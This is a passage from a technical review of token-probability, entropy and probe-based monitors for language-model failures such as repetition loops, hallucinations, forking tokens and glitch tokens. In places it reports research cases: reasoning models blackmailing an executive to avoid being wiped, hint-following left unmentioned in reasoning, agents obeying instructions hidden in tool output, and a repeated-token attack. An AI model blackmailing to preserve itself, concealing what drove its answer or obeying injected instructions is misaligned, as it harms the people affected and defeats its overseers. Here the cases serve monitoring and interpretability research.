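where H̄_t is the average entropy over a window of recent tokens. The onset is the first token of the first cycle of the loop. While the model writes that cycle, the text is still new and its entropy can be normal. Only when the model begins to repeat the cycle can it predict the next token by copying.

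The window delays the alarm further. Suppose ordinary tokens have an average entropy of 0.5 nats, copied tokens have 0.02, and the monitor raises an alarm when the average over 512 tokens falls below 0.1. The alarm then requires about 427 copied tokens in the window. If the first cycle is 100 tokens long, the alarm comes about 527 tokens after the onset.

A shorter window would react sooner but cause more false alarms, because healthy responses also contain short stretches of near-certain text. Limiting those false alarms requires a threshold so strict that the monitor misses most of the loop. On the Apertus validation data with a 1% budget, a 64-token window flagged less than 2% of the tokens in loops, while a 512-token window flagged 67%.

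Low entropy may also be the wrong warning sign. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that entropy dropped towards zero at the start of loops in reasoning models. But before the models began to repeat whole statements, they used more words such as "But" and "Wait", which usually occur where entropy is high. At that stage, they kept returning to the same ideas in different words.

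This suggests that a rise in entropy might give a warning before entropy falls, which an alarm for low entropy would miss. The evidence is indirect, though, because Duan and colleagues counted words from a list of typically high-entropy tokens. The pattern may also be less common in ordinary chat models, which in their tests rarely repeated whole statements and more often repeated digits.

### Probes warn earlier on two of the three models

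The probe in the table reads the activations at one layer. De Negri and colleagues trained it to treat the 256 tokens before the onset as part of the failure, so that it would raise an alarm before the repetition was visible. On Llama, it raised an alarm before the onset in 59% of the loops it flagged, and the median first alarm came 137 tokens before it.

These results show that the activations contain some advance information about loops, but the output probabilities may also contain some. The researchers trained the probe on labelled loops and chose its training method from 26 alternatives, while for the entropy monitor they adjusted only the window length. A better comparison would use a small classifier trained on the sequence of token probabilities, with the same labels and the same 256-token target.

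The probes may also be responding partly to length. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually begin at positions that most healthy responses never reach, so a token's position alone gives some indication of the risk. De Negri and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. None of their untrained baselines tests it fully, because the length rule raises an alarm only when the response reaches the limit. A stronger baseline would raise an alarm at the length that only 5% of healthy validation responses exceed.

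The amount of warning also depends on the false-alarm budget and the prompts. When the researchers reduced the budget from 5% to 1%, the early-warning rate on Apertus fell from 66% to 43%, and the median alarm came 38 tokens after the onset. On prompts from two sources they had left out of training, the early-warning rate at the 5% budget was 46% for Apertus, based on only 24 loops, and 20% for Llama.

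On Mistral, the probe flagged 99% of loops, but it flagged only 26% of those before they began, and the median first alarm came 108 tokens after the onset. Its alarm rate gave no sign that a loop was approaching, since it fell from 4.7% of earlier tokens to 3.1% of the last 256 tokens before the onset. On Apertus, the rate rose from 6.3% to 18.6%.

The researchers also trained low-rank adapters below the Mistral probe to make any signal easier to read. The best adapted version warned before 39% of the loops it flagged, but it too flagged about the same share of tokens just before the loop began as it had earlier. They conclude that the signal may be weak or absent in Mistral until the loop begins.

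Mistral's loops also start earlier, which leaves less time for a warning. The length rule always fires at token 4,096, so its median delay implies that the median loop begins near token 410 on Mistral, 820 on Apertus and 1,140 on Llama. Early onsets lower all early-warning rates, including the rate for random alarms, but they don't explain why the probe's flags don't become more frequent as the onset approaches.

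### What false alarms cost

Suppose 1% of 10,000 responses fail, and a monitor detects 90% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones:

$$\frac{0.90 \times 100}{0.90 \times 100 + 0.05 \times 9{,}900} = \frac{90}{585} \approx 15\%$$

That is good enough for screening, since 585 randomly chosen responses would contain only about six failures. The ten missed failures would be spread among the 9,415 unflagged responses.

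The value of automatic intervention also depends on when the alarms come. If the monitor raised an alarm before the failure began in 11% of the failures it caught, only ten of the 585 alarms would come in time to prevent a failure. If it did so in 66%, 59 would. In both cases, the system would also interrupt 495 healthy responses.

Duan and colleagues' alarm classifies the average activations of each sentence and accumulates the scores as the model reasons. Across eight models, it went off before the repetition in 64% to 76% of cases, on average more than 1,300 tokens in advance. The false-alarm rate was between 24% and 34%, high enough that most alarms would be false if loops were rare. For one model, the alarm had a 76% detection rate and a 28% false-alarm rate. If 1% of 10,000 responses looped, only 76 of its 2,848 alarms would be real.

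The false-alarm rate also has to refer to the right unit. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) studies agents, where a monitor may have several chances to raise a false alarm during one task. With ten independent checks, a false-alarm rate of 5% per check becomes about 40% per task. The effect is much larger for a monitor that checks every token. To raise false alarms on only 5% of 500-token responses, it would need a rate of about one in 10,000 per token, if the tokens were independent.

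A threshold also needs enough healthy examples to support it. Gao calculates that confirming a 5% limit with 95% confidence requires at least 59 independent healthy cases, and the same calculation gives 299 for a 1% limit. Several responses to one prompt do not count as independent cases.

In one of Gao's tests, an activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 for predicting whether an agent would carry out a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. At the threshold for a 5% false-alarm budget, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent did so at least once. Gao required at least 40 such cases and so treats the evidence as insufficient. Two other monitors with a 10% budget had false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test data. These monitors used activations, but the same statistical problems apply to alarms based on token probabilities.

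### The onset of a hallucination

Hallucinations differ from loops in the timing and direction of the signal. Snel and Oh (2025) studied four open-weight models in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, using RAGTruth, a collection of responses in which people have marked the hallucinated passages. Entropy distinguished the first token of a hallucinated passage from normal tokens with an AUROC close to 0.8, but the AUROC for later tokens in the same passage was only slightly above 0.5. The model is therefore most uncertain when it starts the false claim, and becomes more confident as it continues.

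An AUROC of 0.8 is too low for a useful alarm at individual tokens. If the entropies of faithful tokens and the first tokens of hallucinations followed normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold that flagged 1% of faithful tokens would catch about 13% of first tokens. In RAGTruth, about 0.44% of faithful tokens come just before a hallucination, so for every ten thousand faithful tokens there would be about 100 false alarms and six correct ones. Snel and Oh also found that the signal varied widely between responses.

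A detector can do better by combining evidence from several tokens. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, Itkin (2026) gives a bidirectional recurrent network 33 features for each token. They include overlap with the source document, whether the source supports the sentence, and log-probabilities from TinyLlama, a small outside model that reads the finished text. The detector reached a token-level AUROC of 0.840, but it cannot run while the model is writing because it uses later tokens to judge earlier ones.

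Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, tests versions that use only the text so far. The paper treats the onset as a change point, where the features switch from one distribution, p_0, to another, p_1. If both distributions were known, a standard method named CUSUM would add up the evidence for a change:

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln \frac{p_1(x_t)}{p_0(x_t)}\right)$$

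Here x_t stands for the features of token t. Normal tokens tend to keep the total near zero and hallucinated tokens increase it, until it crosses a threshold and triggers an alarm. If D is the KL divergence of p_1 from p_0 and false alarms are on average γ tokens apart, the average delay cannot be much less than

$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{D}$$

for large γ. With D estimated at 3.5 nats and γ = 100, this gives a minimum delay of about 1.3 tokens. The estimate assumes that the features of successive tokens are independent, which they are not, so Itkin describes the minimum as optimistic.

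The actual detectors were much slower. A recurrent network with CUSUM raised its alarm an average of 11.5 tokens after the onset, but caught only 24% of onsets. A simpler classifier that scored each token separately caught 40%, with an average delay of 17.9 tokens. When Itkin counted each missed onset as a delay until the end of the response, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. Hallucinated passages average about 11 tokens, so many alarms would come after the false claim was complete.

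Even these results depend on allowing one false alarm per 100 tokens. If tokens were independent, that rate would produce false alarms in about 70% of clean 120-token responses. The actual share would be lower because consecutive scores are strongly correlated, so false alarms tend to cluster, but the allowance is still much looser than PREWARN's limit of 5% of responses.

Itkin counts an alarm before the hallucination starts as a miss, so the test measures detection, not early warning. It also provides little evidence of how quickly a model's own token probabilities could reveal a hallucination, because the log-probabilities come from TinyLlama and are only some of the 33 features.

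A probe may be able to estimate the probability of a wrong answer before the response begins. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) trains one to predict this probability from the activations on the prompt. The estimate could help decide whether to let the model answer, but it cannot identify the token at which a response will go wrong.

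### What a late alarm is still good for

A late alarm can save computation. The median Apertus loop runs for about 3,280 tokens before it reaches the limit, so stopping it 536 tokens after the onset would avoid more than 80% of them. The system could then discard the repetition and sample again from an earlier point. Researchers searching stored responses can look back from a late alarm to find the onset.

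A slightly late alarm may be acceptable for hallucinations if a service holds back the latest text. If it displayed each token only after the model had written 20 more, an alarm 12 tokens after the hallucination began would still come before the user saw the claim. Holding back text would not help if an agent had already sent an email or deleted a file.

Loops are unusually easy to detect after they start. De Negri and colleagues define them as continuing until the length limit, so a monitor has thousands of tokens in which to detect them, and repetition makes those tokens more predictable and visibly similar. A hallucinated name, by contrast, may last only a few tokens and look like any other name. A harmful answer need not become repetitive or unusually confident, and people may disagree about where the harm begins. The refusal margin can trigger a stop within the first five tokens, long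 before a typical loop starts.

The poor results for entropy on loops, and the better results for probes, may therefore not apply to other failures. The protocol works for any failure with a marked onset. De Negri and colleagues suggest also testing it on harmful content and hallucinated names, but have so far applied it only to loops in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

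## Are the flagged tokens the ones that decide the outcome?

An alarm can come in time but flag a token that doesn't affect the outcome. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives an example in which a model splits its probability between "company" and "company's". The entropy is high, but the choice hardly affects the meaning, as with "big" and "huge".

A token can also determine the answer without looking unusual. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, imagine a model that is asked about the current British head of state and writes the year first. "2021" leads to Queen Elizabeth and "2024" leads to King Charles. If the model gives "2021" a probability of 0.97 and "2024" a probability of 0.03, the entropy at the token that decides the answer is only 0.13 nats, compared with 0.69 for an even split between "company" and "company's".

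### Measuring a token's effect

Sampling many completions from each candidate token can tell these cases apart. Let o_{t,w}(k) be the share of completions that end in answer k after token w at position t. The effect of replacing w with v is the total variation distance between the two sets of answers:

$$d(w, v) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \bigl|o_{t,w}(k) - o_{t,v}(k)\bigr|$$

The distance is 0 if the answers have the same distribution and 1 if they have nothing in common. Suppose 98 of 100 completions from "2021" name Elizabeth and the other two name Charles, while four of 100 from "2024" name Elizabeth and the other 96 name Charles. The distance is ½(0.94 + 0.94) = 0.94. Now suppose there are two possible answers, and 70 of 100 completions from "company" give the first, compared with 68 of 100 from "company's". The distance is 0.02. The difference between these two shares has a standard error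 of about 6.5 percentage points, so 0.02 is no evidence of an effect.

Each distribution can also be compared with o_t, their average weighted by the candidates' probabilities, which describes what the model was likely to do before it chose the token. Before the model writes the year, the chance of Elizabeth is 0.97 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.04, or 95.2%. Writing "2021" raises it only to 98%, because the model was already likely to write "2021", while writing "2024" lowers it to 4%.

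Ivanova and colleagues also used many completions to label positions by whether a model would soon stop reasoning. They kept only the positions where at least 45 of 50 completions agreed.

### Forking tokens

Bigelow and colleagues call a token a "forking token" if replacing it leads to a very different outcome. To look for forking tokens, they had GPT-3.5 answer 30 questions from each of seven tasks, choosing the most likely token at each step. At every position, they took up to ten candidate tokens with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 completions from each. They used a second model to extract the final answers, and a statistical test to look for abrupt changes in the distribution of those answers, o_t, along the response.

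The share of responses with at least one abrupt change ranged from 0% on a coin-flip puzzle to 63% on a task of joining the last letters of four names. It was 43% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. In one response, the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until token 34, when the model wrote "Mia" and the likely outcome abruptly switched to Mia Sara, who was born in a different year.

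Some forks would be easy to find from token probabilities. In a physics question, the outcome changed at the start of the numerical answer, where the model gave "9" a probability of 54% and "8" 29%. Others are harder to guess from the text. In a word problem, the final answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or "by" while adding a detail the solution didn't need.

Because of the 5% cutoff, no alternative qualifies when a token has a probability above 0.95, so the method would not test "2024" in the example about the head of state. The results therefore don't show how often a nearly certain token decides an answer.

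Even unlikely forks can matter when there are many of them. Let h_t be the total probability of the alternatives at position t that would greatly change the outcome. The chance that a sampled response avoids them all is

$$S = \prod_t (1 - h_t)$$

If h_t is 1% at each of 200 tokens, this chance is only 13%. The paper's formula instead subtracts the product of the h_t values from one, which would put almost every long response near 100%, so the reported figures presumably come from multiplying the values of 1 − h_t, as in this example. Averages ranged from 13% on MMLU to 33% on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. On the coin-flip puzzle the average was 20%, although no response had an abrupt change. This can happen because a change that occurs only after an alternative token may not appear in the response the model actually gave.

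### How much is sampling noise

With 30 completions, a share of 50% has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so the shares measured at two neighbouring tokens can easily differ by 13 points even when neither token has any effect. The 2024 formula may have added to this noise. Taken literally, it weights each completion by its probability, even though likely completions already appear more often in the sample, so a few of the 30 could dominate the result.

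Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, repeated the analysis with 200 completions for each candidate. They tested two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 MMLU questions, resampling one at every token and the other, a reasoning model, at every sentence. Most of the apparent token-by-token variation disappeared. The outcome distribution stayed flat or drifted slowly over long stretches, with sharp changes at a few forking points. The remaining differences between repeated estimates shrank roughly with the square root of the number of completions, as sampling error would.

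This result supports the existence of forking tokens but weakens the earlier impression that responses are chaotic throughout. It also means the analysis needs fewer samples, because neighbouring positions within a flat stretch can share them. Smoothing the estimates this way made 30 completions about as informative as 100 when the researchers resampled every fourth token. But on the 21 questions with the largest forks, where accuracy matters most, smoothed estimates were slightly worse than raw ones. Skipping more tokens also reduced accuracy near forks. With 30 completions, going from every fourth token to every sixteenth raised the average error there from 0.07 to 0.16, at which point the method effectively missed the forks.

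### Resampling whole sentences

A chain of reasoning may contain thousands of tokens, few of which mean much alone. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) therefore resample sentences rather than tokens. They argue that sentences are more coherent than tokens and often match single reasoning steps, while a paragraph may combine several. There are also fewer sentences to test. The 20 responses in their study averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

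The responses came from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers chose ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect response to each. At every sentence S they sampled 100 rollouts that began with a new sentence T in its place. They discarded those where T meant much the same as S, and compared the final answers A′ of the rest with the answers A of rollouts that kept S:

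$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{KL}\bigl[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\,\|\,p(A)\,\bigr]$$

If 70% of rollouts with the sentence and 30% of those with a different one reach the right answer, and all the wrong answers are the same, the importance is 0.34 nats. Discarding similar replacements solves the "company" problem because a change of wording no longer counts as an alternative. It also lets a sentence the model nearly always writes score highly if the rare alternatives lead to different answers.

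Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had higher average importance than sentences that recalled facts or calculated. One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counted four bits for each of the five digits, which would have given 20. In sentence 13 it switched to converting the number to decimal, and the share of rollouts reaching the correct answer, 19, rose sharply.

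Cutting off the reasoning and forcing an immediate answer is a common shortcut, but it misses sentence 13. Right after that sentence, the model has chosen a method but hasn't yet done the calculation, so a forced answer is still wrong. The shortcut therefore makes calculations look more important than the plans that led to them. It does take far fewer tokens, and Ivanova and colleagues used it to measure a model's confidence partway through its reasoning.

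### When the model puts the idea back

Removing a sentence may have little effect because the model writes the same idea again a few lines later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by resampling each time the idea returns. It defines resilience as the number of rounds needed to keep the idea out, and then compares outcomes using only rollouts in which the idea never reappears.

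They applied this to a fictional scenario in which a company plans to wipe an AI assistant, and the assistant has access to emails it could use to blackmail the executive in charge. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 responses that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence. The simpler importance measure was about the same for every type of sentence. By the new measure, sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect (0.001 to 0.003 nats) and disappeared after one to four rounds, while sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

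The low score for self-preservation is more informative than the result for planning sentences. A response that never mentions a plan to blackmail is unlikely to contain blackmail, so keeping only such responses almost guarantees that planning sentences will look important. Macar and colleagues caution that their measures cover only the text, so a motive could still influence the model without being written down.

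The effect of a replacement also depends on where it comes from. Sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns barely changed how often the models chose blackmail when they were handwritten or copied from another model. Similar sentences that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The models often ignored or overwrote text that didn't fit their reasoning. Forcing in a token with a probability of one in a million could have the same problem, since it partly tests how a model recovers from strange text.

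Sometimes no single token or sentence decides the outcome. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and picked 40 responses that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then added progressively longer beginnings of each response to a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 endings for each beginning. The share of endings with the hinted answer usually rose gradually as the beginnings got longer. In their ICLR 2026 slides, they describe this as having "no single pivot point". A search for one decisive token would fail here, even with more completions.

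### Training on the highest-entropy fifth

In a study of reinforcement learning, *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition problems. Just over half had an entropy below 0.01, and a fifth had an entropy above 0.672. Words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose" had the highest average entropy, while word endings and pieces of mathematical expressions had the lowest. The researchers call the fifth with the highest entropy "forking tokens", but they did not resample to check whether these tokens changed the outcome.

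They then trained three models with updates from all tokens or from the top fifth only. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Starting model | All tokens | Highest-entropy fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% |

Training the smallest model on the other four-fifths alone made it substantially worse. The largest gain was on AIME 2025, where the 32-billion-parameter model went from 45.6% to 56.7%. That competition has 30 problems, so the difference is about three problems. Responses also became longer, so extra reasoning may account for some of the improvement.

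Tokens with an entropy near zero produce only small updates, so they contribute little even when training includes them. This helps explain how training on a fifth of the tokens can match full training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compared one model before and after reinforcement learning and found that the tenth of tokens with the highest entropy accounted for 70.3% of the change in the model's predictions, and the top half for 99.8%. That comparison covered only 2,048 tokens from mathematics problems. It shows which tokens' predictions change with training, but those tokens may not be the ones that decide the answer.

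Later studies mostly qualify this result rather than contradict it. *TIP* (2026) tested a similar selection in on-policy distillation. Training on only the half of tokens with the highest entropy matched or beat training on all tokens on most benchmarks, but training on fewer often did worse. *TIP* attributes this to discarding useful tokens on which the student model is confident but its teacher disagrees. Wang and colleagues call their own results on a Llama model less convincing because the model scored low with either method.

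Other studies question whether high entropy identifies decisions. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most tokens used for planning have high entropy, but that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens are used for planning. The rest mostly reflect choices of phrasing. The kind of token flagged also depends on the selection rule. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) picks forks by the model's confidence and gets mainly variables, digits and operators rather than words like "however". On AIME 2024, 83% of these forks fell within or just after a key reasoning step.

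*What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) calculates how often total entropy and entropy about content alone would rank two positions differently. If both are normally distributed with correlation r, the chance is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin r$$

Even with a correlation of 0.8, they disagree on about one pair in five.

### Surprisal and the words that should matter

Researchers have also used token probabilities to test whether a model relies on the right words in its input. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Prins, Punzo and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of prompts that differ in only a few decisive words. One prompt correctly labels "Andrei approached the person with a green chair" as ambiguous and the version with "who had a green chair" as unambiguous. The other swaps the two sentences, so both labels are wrong. A model passes if it gives the correct prompt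 a lower perplexity.

The researchers then match the tokens of the two prompts and calculate what share of the total difference in perplexity comes from the decisive words. If those words differ by 3, the full stops by 1 and everything else by 2, the share is 3/6, or 50%. They tested four open-weight models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on tasks covering grammar, ambiguity and stereotypes. The decisive words had more influence than other words, but on the two grammar tasks they accounted for at most half of the difference. On stereotypes, even the full stops contributed. Models could score well on a task without showing the expected pattern.

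The measurements don't establish Prins and colleagues' conclusion that models use cues other than the expected ones, because each token's probability depends on all the text before it. Changing "with" to "who had" may make the words that follow more or less likely, so a difference at the full stop can be a delayed effect of the decisive words. The method shows where the surprisal changes, which may not be where the cause is. To find the cause, researchers would have to vary the other suspected cues as well.

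### When entropy is a fair guide

How far a token can shift the outcome depends on its probability. Since o_t is an average over all the candidates, choosing token w can move it by at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \bigl|o_{t,w}(k) - o_t(k)\bigr| \le 1 - p(w)$$

A token with a probability of 0.99 can therefore change the chance of any answer by at most one percentage point. The average shift, taken over the tokens the sampler might draw, is never larger than the entropy in nats. This limit is less than one percentage point for more than half of the tokens that Wang and colleagues measured. However, many small shifts in the same direction can add up, as they may have done in the responses to hints.

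Low entropy is therefore good evidence that a position has little effect on average. High entropy makes a large effect possible but not certain, because the choice may be between two forms of "company". Entropy is also a poor guide to what would follow an unlikely alternative. If "2024" led to a harmful answer, the position would add about three percentage points to the risk. That could be unacceptable, yet the entropy would still be 0.13 nats. When the sampler draws "2024", its surprisal of 3.5 nats makes it easy to spot.

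Resampling directly tests whether the flagged tokens decide the outcome, but it requires generating many tokens. The GPT-3.5 analysis used about a million tokens per response, which cost roughly $2. *Forking Fast* used 1.77 billion tokens for its two models and 100 questions, about nine million per response. Testing every sentence as in *Thought Anchors* would take about 30 million tokens per response if each rollout ran as long as the rest of the original response. Macar and colleagues name cost as the main limitation of their approach and consider it better suited to offline analysis than to live monitoring.

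*Reasoning Pattern Matters* combines the two methods by using entropy to choose candidate positions and resampling to test them. For a 1,000-token response, comparing two tokens at every position, with 100 completions per token and an average of 500 tokens per completion, would take 100 million generated tokens. Testing only the 20 positions with the highest entropy would take two million. Testing 20 positions drawn at random from the rest would take another two million, but if none were forks, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 14% of the unflagged positions are forks.

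## From a flagged token to an explanation inside the model

Resampling can show that a token changes the outcome, but it doesn't show why the model made that token likely. To find out, researchers look for the part of the model that raised the token's probability, then change that part and check whether the probability falls. They need the model's weights and activations, so outsiders can do this only with open-weight models.

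### Tracing one token through the model

Suppose a screen flags "Sydney" after the words "Our opera tour ends in Australia's capital,". The researcher first reproduces the anomaly by cutting the text just before "Sydney" and running the model once on this fixed prefix, which gives the full distribution over the next token without sampling. If "Sydney" has a probability of only 0.02, the sampler happened to draw an unlikely token, and there may be little to explain. If the probability clearly differs from the original record, the software or the weights may have changed, and the researcher should find out why it differs before looking inside the model.

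The researcher next chooses a similar prompt that the model continues correctly, for comparison. For example, the model might continue "Our museum tour ends in Australia's capital," with "Canberra". This prompt differs from the flagged one by a single word. If both words are single tokens, every other token keeps its position, and the researcher can compare the two runs token by token. A prompt about something else would add many differences unrelated to the error.

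The researcher then takes the logit difference between the observed token and its alternative:

$$m = z(\text{Sydney}) - z(\text{Canberra})$$

Suppose m is 1.10 in the opera run and −0.90 in the museum run. "Sydney" is then three times as likely as "Canberra" after the first prompt, while "Canberra" is about two and a half times as likely as "Sydney" after the second. The explanation has to account for the gap of 2.00 between the two runs. Probabilities would be less sensitive than the logit difference when the model is nearly certain. With two candidates, lowering the logit difference from 8 to 6 moves the probability only from 99.97% to 99.75%.

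The logit lens, which the blog post *interpreting GPT* introduced, helps to find the layer at which the gap appears. A model normally converts only its final internal state into logits. The lens applies the same conversion to the state after each earlier layer, which gives a provisional prediction for every layer. The post tried this on GPT-2, partway through the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "model with 175", the top candidate was "million" at first and a comma by the end, although the correct word was "billion". For the two tours, a 32-layer model might give these logit differences:

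| After layer | Opera run | Museum run | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 1.30 | 0.00 | 1.30 |
| 32 | 1.10 | −0.90 | 2.00 |

Most of the gap appears between layers 16 and 20, but its cause may be in earlier layers. In another of the post's examples, the phrase "when people say plasma" occurs twice. GPT-2 predicted the second "plasma" correctly, but the word became the top candidate only in the last layers. The model must have held information about the word before then in a form the lens couldn't decode.

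To narrow the search from layers to components, researchers use the fact that the internal state is a sum of component outputs. The main components are attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and MLPs, which process each token separately and consist of many units known as neurons. Let x_c be the output of component c, let w_S and w_C be the weights that produce the two logits, and let s be the number by which the model rescales its final state. Then, approximately,

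$$m = \sum_c \frac{(w_S - w_C)\cdot x_c}{s}$$

This calculation is called direct logit attribution. For example, one head in layer 18 might contribute 1.40 in the opera run and 0.10 in the museum run, which would account for 1.30 of the gap. Researchers can also split the sum by the features of a sparse autoencoder. Finding a feature that responds to the Sydney Opera House would suggest that the head carried this association over from the word "opera".

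Activation patching tests the suggestion. The researcher runs the opera prompt again, but replaces the head's output with its output from the museum run. If the logit difference falls to 0.10, the patch has removed half of the gap:

$$\frac{1.10 - 0.10}{1.10 - (-0.90)} = 0.5$$

Attribution predicted a drop of 1.30, but the actual drop was 1.00 because later components offset 0.30 of it. Attribution counts only what a component adds directly to the logits, while patching also includes its effects on later components. "Sydney" is still slightly more likely than "Canberra" after the patch, so the head is only part of the cause.

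A result near zero also needs checking, because a patch that destroyed all the model's information about Australian cities would bring the two logits together too. The researcher should check that both cities still have substantial probabilities and patch other heads for comparison. The reverse patch copies the head's output from the opera run into the museum run to test whether the head is enough to make "Sydney" more likely. Testing other prompts can show whether the explanation applies to more than one sentence, and sampling full answers with the patch in place can show whether the patch corrects the text.

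### Tokens that hardly occur in training

Glitch tokens are vocabulary entries that cause garbled or unrelated output. Waligóra (2024), in *AnomaLLMy*, searched for them in GPT-4 using only the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. Waligóra asked the model to repeat each of the roughly 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary exactly, then examined the distribution for the start of its answer. The most likely token had an average probability of 97.85%.

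Waligóra treated a token as suspect if the entropy exceeded 1.0, if more than 10% of the probability lay outside the top five candidates, or if the top two were less than 50 percentage points apart. Waligóra then repeated the request ten times for each suspect, which confirmed 478 anomalies and cleared 1,143 other tokens. Some false alarms occurred because the probability was divided between versions of a word that differed only in spaces or capital letters. In 413 of the anomalies, which Waligóra classifies as major, most of the ten answers were wrong. The whole search cost $24.39, or about five cents per anomaly.

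One major anomaly was "atrigesimal". When Waligóra used it as the name of a function in a short program, GPT-4 correctly gave the program's output as 42, but replaced the function's name with five different ones, including "webElementX" and "stabilstate".

Waligóra suggests that such tokens occurred in the text used to build the vocabulary but hardly at all in the model's training data, and notes that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. Adding a space before "atrigesimal" makes the tokeniser split it into three other tokens, and the anomaly disappears. This is evidence that the token causes the anomaly, but the test changes the input and doesn't show what goes wrong inside the model.

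The evidence from inside models comes from *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024), a study of open-weight models. A model stores an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that it looks up whenever the token occurs in its input. Training adjusts an input embedding to improve predictions only when its token occurs, but many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step. The embedding of a token that never occurs therefore shrinks towards zero. For most models, this allowed Land and Bartolo to rank tokens by the size of their input embeddings.

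Some models use the same embeddings for input and output. For these, the researchers average the embeddings of tokens known to be unused and measure how far each token's embedding E_i points away from that average u:

$$C_i = 1 - \frac{E_i \cdot u}{\|E_i\|\,\|u\|}$$

A small value suggests that training hardly used token i either. The researchers then prompt the model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of tokens, and they treat a token as confirmed if its probability stays below 1%.

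OLMo's training data are public, so the researchers could also count how often each token occurred in them. The embedding measures followed these counts across ten orders of magnitude, which is strong evidence that unusual embeddings reflect rarity in training. But the researchers did not change any embeddings to see whether the anomalies disappeared. A direct test would train only the embeddings of one glitch token, on text that contains it, and check whether the model could then repeat the token.

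The path from a low probability to an undertrained embedding is therefore pieced together from two studies. Waligóra started with probabilities but had no access to GPT-4's embeddings, while Land and Bartolo started with embeddings and used probabilities to confirm their candidate tokens. The results overlap, as Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many tokens that were undertrained in open models with a related vocabulary.

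A low probability can also have a harmless cause. Jamba, another open model, gave its start-of-text marker a probability of at most about 10⁻⁸, even though the marker had clearly occurred in training. Such markers normally occur only in a model's input, so the model is not normally trained to predict them.

### Why models fail to repeat a word

A model asked to repeat a word many times may drift into unrelated text, which can include memorised training data. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for this failure that has better experimental evidence than the explanation for glitch tokens. But the researchers started with this known failure and a pattern in the model's attention, not with token probabilities.

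Language models tend to give the first token of a text far more attention than other tokens, a pattern called an attention sink. Yona and colleagues traced it to two steps. The first attention layer marks the first token, and a few neurons in an early MLP layer then add very large values to the marked token's internal state, which attracts attention in later layers. In Llama 2, a long run of one repeated word received about as much attention as a first token normally does.

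This happens because an attention head produces a weighted average over the text so far. If a prompt had five tokens of instructions followed by 500 copies of "poem", equal weights would give the instructions only about 1% of the average. The result would be nearly the same as for the single word "poem", so the model would treat the copies as first tokens too. Yona and colleagues prove that the difference between the two results disappears as the number of copies grows. In practice, the effect appeared after about 450 repetitions in Llama 1 and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B.

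Setting the responsible neurons to zero shrank the abnormally large internal states for both first tokens and repeated ones. A gentler patch copied a neuron's value at the second token, where the neuron is normally inactive, to all later tokens. In the published example, the model with this patch kept repeating the word. Across three models and five benchmarks, the patch changed scores by less than two percentage points.

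The explanation also predicted that the problem could be triggered without repetition. Yona and colleagues found that different attention heads mark different groups of tokens, so two different tokens from the same group should disrupt the head that handles them. "Sch" followed by "Com" did produce abnormally large internal states.

The evidence linking these states to the failure is weaker. Yona and colleagues show only a few outputs before and after the patch, do not measure how often the new attack succeeds, and do not explain how a sink leads a model to produce memorised text. Repeating some words, such as "dust", also creates no sink in Llama 2.

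A probability screen might have found this failure, because the word that breaks a long repetition should have high surprisal. A researcher could then compare the logits of that word and the repeated one, using a shorter repetition as the normal case. But the screen would flag the first unrelated word, while the cause lies in the hundreds of copies before it and in a layer near the input.

### What keeps a loop going

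Repetition loops show clearly in token probabilities, though usually too late to serve as a warning. Duan and colleagues first measured the drop in entropy and the rise in the top logits at the start of a loop. They then compared the activations at the same word, such as "But", in successive cycles and found that they became almost identical. However, they had selected these responses because the text repeated, so the probabilities described a failure that was already known.

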